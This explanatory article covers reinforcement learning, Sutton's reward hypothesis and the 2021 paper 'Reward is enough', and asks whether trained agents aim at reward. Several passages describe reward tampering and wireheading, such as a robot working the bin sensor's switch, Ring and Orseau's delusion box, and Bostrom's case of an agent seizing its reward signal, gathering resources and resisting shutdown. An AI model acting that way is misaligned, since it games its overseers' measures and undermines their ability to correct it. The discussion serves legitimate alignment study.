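# "Reward is enough" and the question of whether trained agents aim at reward

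## What reward, policy and goal mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that scores what has just happened. Game-playing programs and walking robots learn this way, and chatbots do for part of their training. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich enough world requires the abilities people call intelligence. Many people have also assumed that an agent, once trained on reward, will want reward. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), argued in 2022 that in general it will not.

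The phrase "maximises reward" has several meanings in discussions of reward, policy and goal, and one example can show how they differ. A wheeled robot with a camera and an arm works in an office. A sensor in the lid of a bin outputs +1 whenever a piece of rubbish drops in and 0 at all other times. The designer who set this up wants a clean office.

### Agent, environment and policy

An agent is anything that takes in observations and outputs actions. Silver and colleagues write this as Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where the action A at time t depends on the history H, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The environment takes in the action and returns the next observation, possibly with some randomness.

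Silver and colleagues count only the part that makes decisions as the agent. Everything else, including the body, belongs to the environment. The robot's arm, wheels and camera are therefore part of the environment, along with the desks, the people who leave cans on them, and the sensor in the bin. The reward comes from that sensor, which the arm could in principle reach.

An observation usually shows only part of the state of the world. For example, the camera does not show the can behind the desk. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that sees a door from inside a maze. The same image may fit several places, each of which calls for a different action, so the agent needs some memory of how it got there.

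The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A policy can be fixed or random. With a random policy, the robot might reach for a can at arm's length nine times in ten and drive past it otherwise. Early in training the parameters are more or less arbitrary, so the robot's movements are too.

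Accounts of reinforcement learning differ on where the reward goes. Silver and colleagues class reward as a special kind of observation, so a policy could in principle read it. In Murphy's general scheme, the policy picks an action from an internal state, which the agent updates from its actions and observations, while the rewards go to a separate learning algorithm that revises the parameters. If the designer builds the bin robot so that the +1 goes only to the learning algorithm, the network never receives that number as an input, and anything inside it that represents reward must have come from indirect evidence, such as which movements the training strengthened.

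### Whose goal?

The word "reward" has a second ambiguity. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that many texts define both a reward signal, which the agent receives, and a reward function. In some texts the two are identical, while in others the signal carries only limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true" reward function, which holds the goals people really have for the agent. In the second case, if a pen falls into the bin and the sensor issues +1, the signal goes up but the true reward does not. Arguments about whether an agent pursues reward quickly become confused when one side means the signal and the other means the function. For the dispute about trained agents, the relevant meaning is the plainer one, the number that the setup issues.

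"Goal" is also ambiguous, because it can belong to the designer or to the agent, and people switch between the two without noticing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a formal study of Sutton's claim, separately treats the case where a designer has a goal in mind for a separate learning agent. The designer has her own stream of observations and preferences about how that stream should go, and she gives the agent a learning signal that reflects those preferences. In the office example, the designer walks round at six o'clock and looks at the floor, while the robot gets camera frames. Her goal concerns what she sees at six, and the sensor is her attempt to convey it.

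The attempt to express a goal as a reward can fail before any learning starts. A robot can collect +1 repeatedly by tipping the bin out on the carpet and filling it again, and under this reward that is excellent performance. Murphy treats this as misspecification, where an agent may maximise the reward without giving the user what she wanted. This gap between the designer's goal and the reward would exist even if the agent maximised reward in every sense of the phrase.

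### Return and value

The reward at a single moment is a poor guide to action. Driving across the room towards a can earns 0, and so does spinning on the spot. The quantity that matters is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. In Murphy's notation:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has two cans in its tray. In three steps, it drives up to the bin, drops in the first can, then drops in the second, earning rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The return from the first step is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71, where a plain sum would give 2. If the robot spins on the spot for one step before setting off, every reward arrives a step later and the return drops to 0.9 × 1.71, about 1.54. So discounting favours speed, even though the sensor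 doesn't measure it.

When γ is 0, the return is just the immediate reward, which on the first step is 0 whether the robot drives or spins, so the agent has no reason to cross the room. Murphy also interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step, which gives a rough idea of how far ahead the agent looks for a given γ. At ten steps a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds, which is far too short for a robot that needs half a minute to reach the kitchen.

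The designer chooses the discount, and it forms part of the problem. Silver and colleagues allow several objectives, including a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum and an average reward per step. If two designers have the same robot and sensor but one uses a discount of 0.95 and the other 0.999, they have set different problems, and the best behaviour for one may be bad for the other.

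Cans slip and people get in the way, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The theory therefore uses the expected return, which is the average return over these chance events. A value function gives the expected return from a particular situation under a particular policy. Suppose the robot is holding its only can over the bin, the can drops in eight times out of ten, and the run ends there either way. The value of that situation is 0.8. One step earlier, as the robot rolls up to the bin, the value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though that step earns nothing. Under a policy that always turns away from the bin, the value of that earlier situation is 0.

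Temporal-difference learning is a common way for an agent to estimate these values from experience. After each step, the algorithm moves its old estimate a little way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. Suppose the estimate for rolling up to the bin is 0.5, the reward is 0, and the discounted next estimate is 0.72. If the algorithm closes a tenth of the gap each time, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.72 − 0.5), or 0.522. Over many runs, the value of the final drop spreads back to the approach, then the pick-up, then the drive across the room.

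### Two ways of learning a policy

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The robot tries actions, and the algorithm compares the returns that followed and shifts the policy's parameters to make the actions with better returns more likely. Many versions also train a value estimate to make the updates less noisy, but the trained robot can act without it, and the policy itself never has to predict reward. A model-based agent learns to predict the outcome and reward of each action and chooses by those predictions, for instance by searching through possible sequences of moves. Murphy says the motive is to reduce interaction with the world, since other methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a serious problem when each one uses a physical arm in a real office. In practice the two approaches can overlap, because a designer can have the robot plan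 with its model while it acts, or use the model only during training to improve a policy that later runs alone.

### Four meanings of "maximises reward"

Someone who says "the bin robot maximises reward" may be talking about the problem the designer set, the algorithm that changed the policy, how the finished policy behaves, or what that policy aims at.

The sentence is true as a description of the problem, even before the robot has moved. The designer has specified an environment, a reward signal and a way of adding up the rewards, and the problem is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Much of the theory stays at this level. Silver and colleagues state that they do not go into the nature of the agent. They study the problem and the intelligence that any solution to it might need.

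A problem can be defined as maximising reward even if the training algorithm doesn't try to maximise it. Suppose the designer records a colleague steering the robot by remote control for a week and trains the network to copy him. The algorithm makes the robot's movements more like the colleague's and doesn't use the bin sensor. She can still grade the result by its return, so the problem hasn't changed, but the training could raise the return only through the colleague's skill. Exploration bonuses are a less obvious case. Murphy describes these as extra reward for actions the agent has rarely tried, which designers add so that it will learn something useful about the world. An algorithm with such a bonus works to increase the sum of the sensor's reward and the bonus, rather than the sensor's reward alone.

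Suppose the designer now drops the recordings and uses a plain policy-gradient method. The algorithm pushes expected return upwards with each update, and it is fair to call that maximising reward, but the policy may not reach the maximum. Murphy notes that these methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve even if a quite different one would do far better. The office has a few cans on the desks and dozens of bottles in the kitchen, behind a door. Opening the door takes twenty correct movements in a row, and none of the first nineteen is rewarded. The robot almost never completes the sequence by chance, so the updates have nothing to strengthen. It becomes very good at collecting the desk cans and leaves the bottles where they are, so its return stays far below the maximum even though the algorithm worked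 as it should.

A claim about behaviour must also specify the environment. After a better training run, the robot could open the door, clear the kitchen and earn as much reward as any policy could in that building. Its behaviour would maximise reward there, but the same robot, with its parameters frozen, might earn almost nothing in a building with sliding doors.

In the first building, though, the policy behaves as well as it can, and it is still unclear what it aims at. During training, the agent received +1 only when rubbish went into the bin. A policy that steers towards rubbish being in the bin would make the same movements as one that steers towards the +1. So would a policy that steers towards clear surfaces, as long as the bin was the only place to put things. All three would earn the same returns, so the returns cannot have favoured one over the others. Other factors may favour one,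 such as which is easier for a network to represent or which took shape first, but these facts about networks and training are not part of the definition of the problem.

A robot may have nothing like a human wish, so "aim" needs a definition that doesn't depend on one. A workable definition is that a policy aims at whatever its choices keep tracking when things that always occurred together in training are separated. To separate rubbish from reward, the designer could fit a lever that sets off the sensor without any rubbish, and put a second bin beside it with no sensor. Suppose the robot can tell what each one does. If it still carries its can to the bin without a sensor, it is tracking rubbish. If it leaves the can on the floor and works the lever, it is tracking the reward, or at least the sensor. The robot has to understand the lever for the test to work, because one that rolls past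 an unfamiliar lever may simply have no information about what it does. The test may also have no clean result. A simple policy might be a bundle of habits, such as reaching when a can is near and turning when a wall is near, and in a strange enough room it would not steer towards anything in particular.

A low return does not rule out an aim at reward either. A model-based robot might predict the reward from each sequence of moves and always carry out the one with the highest prediction. Of the designs here, it can best be described as aiming at reward, or at least at the reward its model predicts. If its model places the bin in the wrong corner, the robot will drop cans on the carpet all day and earn nothing, while a policy-gradient robot whose network does not predict reward fills the bin.

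## The reward hypothesis and early fears of reward-seeking machines, to 2020

Long before he stated the reward hypothesis, Sutton wrote in 1992 that part of the appeal of reinforcement learning was that it is "in a sense the whole AI problem in a microcosm". *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides on the hypothesis, begins with that line. Sutton put the hypothesis on his website in 2004. Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, gave a lecture about it in 2017, and Sutton and Andrew Barto included it in the second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, in 2018.

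The wording hardly varies between these places. Sutton's claim is about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Any of these, he says, can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected "cumulative sum" of "a received scalar signal", which he calls reward. The textbook doesn't prove this, but Sutton and Barto say that the idea has turned out to be flexible in practice, and they give examples. Researchers have taught a robot to walk by rewarding it at each step in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze often gets −1 for every step until it escapes, and a chess program can get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

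### What the wording leaves open

The "goals and purposes" could be the designer's or the machine's, and Sutton and Barto use both senses. They write that the agent's goal is, informally, to maximise the total reward it receives, but they also tell designers to choose rewards so that maximising them also achieves "our goals". The hypothesis is true if every goal a person might have for a machine can be written as a reward, whatever the machine itself ends up aiming at.

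Because the claim covers "all" goals, a single goal that no reward can express would refute it. Littman raised some possible counterexamples in his lecture. A cautious person may prefer an action that is worse on average but avoids the worst outcome. Someone who loves a song does not want to hear it all day. Littman thought a designer might handle both cases by adjusting the reward, for example by giving bad outcomes extra weight. He was less sure that the single-minded pursuit of anything describes people well, since they spend much of their lives working out what they ought to aim for.

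"Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase in Sutton's sentence, and the strength of the hypothesis depends on it. If any reward is allowed, the hypothesis is trivially true of behaviour, because one can always define a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. By this standard, a stone maximises its reward by lying still. To be substantial, the hypothesis would have to limit which rewards count or require the description to be useful, for instance because a learning algorithm could work from it, but Sutton's sentence does neither.

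Maximizing an expected sum of rewards also involves choices that are easy to miss. Suppose one office robot collects 50 cans every day, and another collects 100 on half the days and none on the rest. With +1 per can, their expected totals are equal, although most designers would prefer the reliable one. The term "cumulative sum" also doesn't specify whether later rewards are discounted, which can matter. In an exercise in the textbook, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that it isn't improving. The robot earns as much for escaping after ten thousand steps as after twenty, so the reward gives it no incentive to escape faster.

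A "scalar" is a single number, so a designer who cares about clean floors, quiet and the safety of the people in the office has to decide in advance how much noise a clean floor is worth. The word "received" raises a different problem, because it means that the quantity to maximise is the signal itself, even when a pen in the bin has set it off. Sutton and Barto stipulate that the computation of reward is outside the agent, even when the hardware sits inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. That is sensible in theory, but it does not stop the bin robot from reaching the sensor with its arm.

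Mathematicians and computer scientists have since made these phrases precise enough to test. Abel, Precup and colleagues began a systematic study in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate claim to disprove the hypothesis for rewards that depend only on the latest step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's three dogmas, and recommends keeping a more nuanced version of it while dropping the other two entirely.

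### McCarthy's definition of intelligence

The hypothesis concerns goals and doesn't directly address intelligence. A definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, links the two. His *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical advantages such as strength, so a robot that reaches more cans because its arm is longer isn't more intelligent.

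McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Under the reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Together, these imply that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximise expected reward, and that a method that could do this for any reward in any environment would be a complete solution to AI. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney) notes that the hypothesis becomes much more important for anyone who also accepts McCarthy's definition.

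Sutton accepts both. In 2020 he published a paper about the definition, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. Hanson, who interviewed him on AIhub in October 2021, suggested that on Sutton's view an agent that tries to maximise reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent. Sutton said this was "not unfair" but found it complicated, and went back to McCarthy's formula as the simpler answer.

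McCarthy himself was more guarded. When his imaginary questioner asks for a solid definition of intelligence that does not refer to human intelligence, he answers "Not yet", because nobody can say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, some understood and some not. He also complained that chess programs reached grandmaster level by using large amounts of computation in place of understanding. Someone who defines intelligence purely as success at goals has no reason to object to this, since the program wins either way.

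McCarthy's list of a dozen branches of AI does not include reinforcement learning, although he says that some branches are surely missing. In the approach he put first, a program holds its goals as sentences in a logical language and infers which actions would achieve them. His definition fits that approach as well as it fits Sutton's. The argument relies on the reward hypothesis to express goals as numbers, so it is only as strong as that hypothesis.

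Even if both premises are true, the argument applies only to a method that works for every reward and every environment. A machine that maximises one particular reward, such as a thermostat, may need very little intelligence. The argument also does not address whether such a general method exists, how much experience it would need, or what a system trained by it would aim at.

### Where rewards come from

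The reward that best expresses a goal may be a poor one to learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed this in simulations based on evolution. (Barto is Sutton's co-author on the textbook, and Satinder Singh later co-wrote "Reward is enough".) Their paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, begins by correcting the usual diagram, in which reward arrives from the outside world. An animal's reward signals always come from inside its body, for example from the dopamine system. The world supplies food, and the animal's own evolved machinery turns it into reward.

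Their framework therefore has two scores. A fitness function F assigns a number to an agent's whole life history. A reward function r gives the agent a number to learn from at each step. To evaluate a reward function, they place an agent that uses it in randomly drawn environments, let it learn for a lifetime, and average the resulting fitness. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average. Fitness represents the designer's goal, and the agent never receives the fitness score.

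In one experiment, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, which barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from life to life. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step after a drink. The agent learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates the discounted future reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

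The obvious choice is to reward what fitness rewards, with one value for being not hungry and another for everything else. Many other reward functions did better. The best one found gave these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and the penalty had to be about the right size. When it was too large, the agent avoided thirst but didn't eat often enough.

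Sutton and Barto warn in their textbook against rewarding subgoals. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game. The agents that drank too much made the same kind of mistake. But a small reward for the subgoal worked better than rewarding the goal alone, because the agent had only one lifetime to discover that water leads to food. Q-learning of this kind would eventually find the best policy for any reward function, so the advantage depends on the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues suggest a further reason why the simplest fitness-based rewards, which were positive for eating and 0 otherwise, did so badly. The agent's initial estimates of how good each action is are all close to 0. If most situations give a slightly negative reward, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than actions it hasn't, which pushes it to explore. The simplest fitness-based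 rewards were never negative, so they didn't have this effect.

Their other experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. When the agent opens a closed box, the food inside escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 for being hungry with a half-open box and −0.05 for other hungry states. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned to open boxes when the food appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. A later journal article by the same three with Jonathan Sorg, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, develops the framework further.

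An observer who saw only the first 10,000 steps would say that these agents liked opening boxes. The designer's goal was food, but the reward also depended on the state of the boxes, and the agents' behaviour followed the reward. So even if a reward can express the designer's goal, she may do better to train on a different one. But Q-learners choose actions using estimates of future reward, so the experiments don't show what happens when an agent makes no such estimates.

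### Agents that aim at reward by definition

Writers on the safety of advanced AI mostly began from idealised agents in which an estimate of future reward makes every decision. The most influential is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of a perfectly general agent. At step k, AIXI has a record of its past actions a, observations o and rewards r. It chooses its next action by this rule:

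aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w

where w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that outputs o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when its input is a₁ … aₘ.

AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its past actions. Each program is a theory of how the world works. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of its length ℓ, so simpler theories count for more. For each action it could take now, AIXI adds up the rewards that each theory predicts until a final step m, assuming it also chooses the best action at every later step. It then averages these totals using the weights and takes the action with the highest average. No computer can run the full rule, because no general procedure can determine what every program will output.

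Suppose AIXI controls the bin robot from the previous section, and two theories fit its record: +1 arrives either when rubbish enters the bin or when the switch in the sensor closes. Say the rubbish program is 10 bits long and the switch program 12 (real ones would be far longer). AIXI then weights the theories 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. The robot can drop one can into the bin, which earns 1 on either theory, or work the switch with its gripper, which earns 0 on the rubbish theory and 10 on the switch theory. Dropping the can has an expected reward of 1 and working the switch has 0.2 × 10 = 2, so AIXI works the switch, although it gives the rubbish theory four times the weight.

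AIXI aims at reward in the strictest sense, by definition, because the rule that picks its actions includes the sum of rewards. Nobody trained AIXI, so it has no habits left over from training that might direct it toward something else. A robot trained with a policy-gradient method need not calculate a sum of rewards to choose its actions.

Daniel Dewey applied this picture to future machines in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Designers can try to arrange for reward to arrive only when people get what they want, but a sufficiently capable agent will look for ways to get the reward without satisfying them. Dewey proposed an alternative agent, which he called a value learner. It starts with many candidate utility functions, which score how good possible histories of the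 world would be, and gives each function a probability that it updates with evidence. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility across the candidates. A value learner in the office could treat a +1 from the sensor as evidence that the designer wants rubbish in the bin. If it had pressed the switch itself, the +1 would not be evidence of what she wants.

For agents whose rule resembles AIXI's, Dewey's conclusion follows as long as the agent can seize its reward and the reward is worth the effort. He extended it to any advanced AI built on reinforcement learning, which requires the further premise that training with rewards produces a network that chooses its actions by expected reward. Whether it does depends on how training shapes the network. Dewey's formulas describe an agent that already chooses this way.

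In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that changes the agent's inputs in any way the agent chooses. For the office robot, the box would be a programmable filter on everything its camera and bin sensor send to it. A reinforcement learning agent can set the box to deliver the highest possible reward at every step. It can't get more reward without the box, and nearly every other course of action would get it less, so it uses the box. After that, only damage to this setup can lower its reward. Ring and Orseau concluded that if the environment can also alter the agent's code, then under reasonable conditions the agent behaves as if its only task were to survive.

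Ring and Orseau compared the reward-seeking agent with three other designs. An agent with a fixed goal also used the box, because it judged its success by its observations and the box could fake those. An agent that sought to predict its inputs could use the box to make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that sought knowledge of its environment left the box alone, since inputs it had written itself would teach it nothing. The weakness therefore affects any agent whose success depends only on what reaches its inputs, not just agents that seek reward. Ring and Orseau reached these conclusions, too, by defining what each agent maximises and working out what it would do with the box.

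The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine whose final goal is to maximise its future reward signal can take control of the signal and hold it at its maximum. He called this wireheading, an older term that recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. After taking control of the signal, the machine would still have a reason to acquire resources, to keep the signal going for longer and to protect it from anyone who might switch it off.

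Bostrom also considered whether a reinforcement learner might acquire other goals as it learns. He answered that it learns better estimates of which situations lead to reward, and that its final goal, in so far as it has one, stays the same. He concluded that any reinforcement learner whose model of the world is good enough to reveal the option of wireheading is likely to take it. This is a fair account of a system that consults estimates of future reward whenever it acts. But Bostrom applied it to reinforcement learners in general, and for a trained policy that contains no such estimates, he assumed what is in question, that it aims at reward. His qualification "in so far as" allows for a policy with no final goal, but he did not mention a policy with a final goal other than reward.

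Tom Everitt and Hutter looked for a remedy in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their design, as in Dewey's, the agent uses the reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent might still prefer actions that produce favourable evidence, so Everitt and Hutter restricted which actions it may take. They defined the restriction in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so the designer does not have to list every way of tampering. In 2019 they worked with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna to analyse reward tampering using causal diagrams. In one design they examined, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so a plan to rewrite that function gets no credit for the higher rewards the new function would give.

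Everitt and his co-authors ask what an agent would gain by tampering if it chose its actions to maximise a stated objective. They derive their answers from the objective and the causal structure, and these answers can help someone building an agent that plans explicitly. A designer who trains a policy by trial and error would first have to show that the policy plans in this way and identify the objective it plans to maximise.

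### "Utility ≠ Reward"

Two writers questioned that step in 2019. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler objected to safety discussions that treat reward as the agent's own utility function. He wrote that training mechanisms are separate from the agents they produce, and that reward guides training but is not something the agent values. Vladimir Mikulik's short essay "Utility ≠ Reward" centres on the same distinction. He adapted the essay from a talk on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a longer report he wrote with Evan Hubinger, Joar Skalse and others.

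Mikulik separates being optimised for something from optimising for it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans are good at it, but few of them care about replication for its own sake. If they did, he remarks, donating eggs and sperm would be far more popular. Similarly, people have refined the design of the bottle cap for a purpose, but a bottle cap has no goals. So knowing that training selected a policy for high reward does not tell us whether the policy has a goal, or which goal it has.

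His example is an agent that earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red. The designer then freezes the policy and moves it to new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. The agent might still find the exits, or it might twitch or walk into walls. It might also navigate skilfully to the red objects and ignore the doors, which would suggest that it had learned to pursue red things. As with the bin robot's possible aims, the training rewards could not distinguish pursuing red things from pursuing exits.

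Mikulik uses "utility" loosely, for whatever a system pursues. The longer report distinguishes more strictly between the base objective, which the training process selects for, and the mesa-objective, which the trained system itself pursues, if it pursues anything. He admits that nobody had a good way to find out a system's mesa-objective. Researchers could infer it from behaviour or look for it inside the network. He preferred the second approach, although little such work existed at the time.

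If Mikulik is right, an agent has less reason to use a delusion box. An agent that seeks red things gains nothing from a box that only raises its reward, though it might use one that filled its camera with red. Dewey and Bostrom feared that an agent would pursue its reward too literally, which suggests that a better reward would help. Mikulik's distinction raises a worry they did not have, that a designer could write a perfect reward, train on it, and still get a system that behaves well in training but pursues something else in an unfamiliar situation. He expected the system's objective to differ from the reward by default, partly because a proxy is often easier to learn.

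The weakest part of Mikulik's argument is his inference that reward cannot be the policy's objective because the policy usually does not receive it as an input. He assumes that nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to, but people pursue things they will never observe, such as a good reputation after death. A policy with a rich enough model of its situation could work out that a training process exists and aim at a high score in it. The missing input makes such an aim harder to learn but does not rule it out. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* later gave a fuller argument about policy-gradient training.

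Leaving reward out of the agent's input is also a design choice. In the comments on the essay, one reader asked what would happen if the agent could see its reward during training. He imagined that humans had evolved with a small light in the corner of their vision, which came on whenever they did something that increased the number or fitness of their descendants. Evolution could hardly make people care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it, but it might well have made them care about the light. They could later have discovered that the light was produced by a physical mechanism and that they could switch it on themselves.

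## What the 2021 paper "Reward is enough" claims

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published "Reward is enough" in May 2021 in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, as article 103535 of volume 299. All four worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper has no new experiments or theorems, and it is described as a thought experiment in McGill University lecture slides based on it.

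Silver and colleagues begin by observing that AI researchers have tended to study each ability separately, with its own problem and its own measure of success. Perception researchers trained systems to recognise objects, and language researchers had them parse sentences or judge the mood of a text. Researchers who studied social behaviour often looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

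Silver and colleagues propose a single objective, reward, for all the abilities associated with intelligence. They think this would explain why an ability exists as well as what it does. For example, training a system to tell crocodiles from logs doesn't explain why the distinction matters, whereas an animal needs it to avoid being eaten. A single objective would also determine how the abilities fit together, which is hard to arrange when separate teams have built them for separate purposes.

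### Two claims under one title

The paper's main claim, the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", that is, as means to it. On this view, an agent that maximises reward will see, remember, plan and talk because these abilities help it get more reward.

Like the reward hypothesis, this claim can be made trivially true. A designer could reward each ability directly, for instance by giving an agent reward for grammatical sentences. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this but say they mean something much stronger, that the abilities will arise from a reward for something else, such as staying fed or keeping a kitchen clean.

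The hypothesis doesn't depend on how anyone finds the reward-maximising behaviour. Silver and colleagues allow that a good agent might use algorithms nobody has discovered yet. They make a separate claim about how to build one, which can be called the learning conjecture. It says that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become intelligent. They say if this is right, it offers a complete path to artificial general intelligence.

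"Reward is enough" offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency (how much experience a reinforcement learning agent would need). It also acknowledges that how fast and how far the agent progresses will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the algorithm's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends to find first), and that one can construct environments where learning fails.

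The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the conjecture is false. A robot might need to understand doors to clear the whole office, even if no robot trained there ever learns to open one. Sutton made the same distinction in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), his interview with Stephen Hanson, when he said, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Hanson had asked why the paper included so little about how an agent builds a model of the world. Sutton answered that an agent needs a model to get reward, so specifying the reward is enough to make the agent create one.

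### The argument in steps

Silver and colleagues don't set out their argument as premises and conclusions, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A reward can express many of the goals that people and animals have.
2. Some environments, such as the natural world, are so complex that an agent can earn a high return only if it perceives, remembers, plans, deals with others and so on.
3. This is true for a great many rewards, including very simple ones.
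4. So behaviour that maximises almost any of these rewards in such an environment will show the abilities people associate with intelligence. (This is the hypothesis.)
5. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its return will eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly demands.
6. Researchers can build agents that do this in complex environments with a feasible amount of experience.
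7. So strong trial-and-error learners in rich environments will in practice become generally intelligent. (This is the learning conjecture.)

The argument in "Reward is enough" doesn't need a claim as strong as Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that a reward can express every goal. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn against confusing that hypothesis with their own, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* draws the same distinction. A single goal that no reward can express would refute Sutton's hypothesis, but it wouldn't refute the reward-is-enough hypothesis as long as enough other goals required intelligence.

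The hypothesis depends mostly on which abilities rich environments demand. Silver and colleagues write that any behaviour that maximises reward in such environments "must necessarily exhibit those abilities". This claim is most plausible for behaviour that actually reaches the maximum. A bin robot that collects the cans from desks but ignores the kitchen earns steady reward with very little understanding of the office.

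The maximum reward also depends on the agent. Silver and colleagues stipulate that an agent has limited memory and limited time to think. Prey that takes too long to decide whether to run, for example, may be caught by a lion. "Maximising reward" must therefore mean doing as well as the agent's limits allow. If those limits are tight enough, the agent's best policy may be a few reflexes, however rich the environment.

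"Reward is enough" uses the same limit to argue that agents must learn. An early human born in the Arctic would need to know about polar bears and ice, while one born in Africa would need to know about lions and mud. No brain could hold in advance the knowledge needed for every possible life, so the agent has to learn what its own life requires. Some knowledge still has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle that meets a lion has no time to learn about lions.

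In places the argument comes close to being true by definition. Silver and colleagues write that if an environment needs social intelligence, maximising reward will produce it. This must be true if "needs" means that no agent can earn the maximum reward without social intelligence. The substantive question is which environments need which abilities, and here the paper relies on examples. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the paper's claim almost meaninglessly vague, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) rejected the use of a single number as the reward.

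The step from demand to learning is less certain, as the robot stuck at the kitchen door shows. Repeated demand produces an ability only if the agent sometimes stumbles on a part of it that earns reward, or can tell in some other way that it is getting closer. The words "in practice" in the conjecture depend on the assumption that agents in rich environments usually do one or the other.

### The squirrel and the pebbles

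In the squirrel example, the animal's brain is the agent. Its body is part of the environment, along with the trees, the weather and the other squirrels. The reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To eat, the squirrel must tell good nuts from bad, know something about nuts, and control its paws well enough to collect them. It will be less hungry later if it stores some nuts, so it has to plan where to put them and remember where they are. Other squirrels steal, so it does better still if it can bluff about where its stores are. Although the reward measures only hunger, maximizing it requires perception, knowledge, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence.

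Silver and colleagues use the example of a squirrel picking up nuts to show how earning a simple reward can require sophisticated behaviour in a complicated world. Nuts vary in size and shape, and they lie on branches, under leaves or in soil, in wind, rain or snow. The squirrel's own body also changes as it ages or gets hurt.

Silver and colleagues then change the squirrel's reward. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, its freedom from pain or its reproductive success would still need to see, move and handle things. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents the squirrel example as a definition of intelligence, but Silver and colleagues take their definition from McCarthy and use the squirrel to explain where abilities come from.

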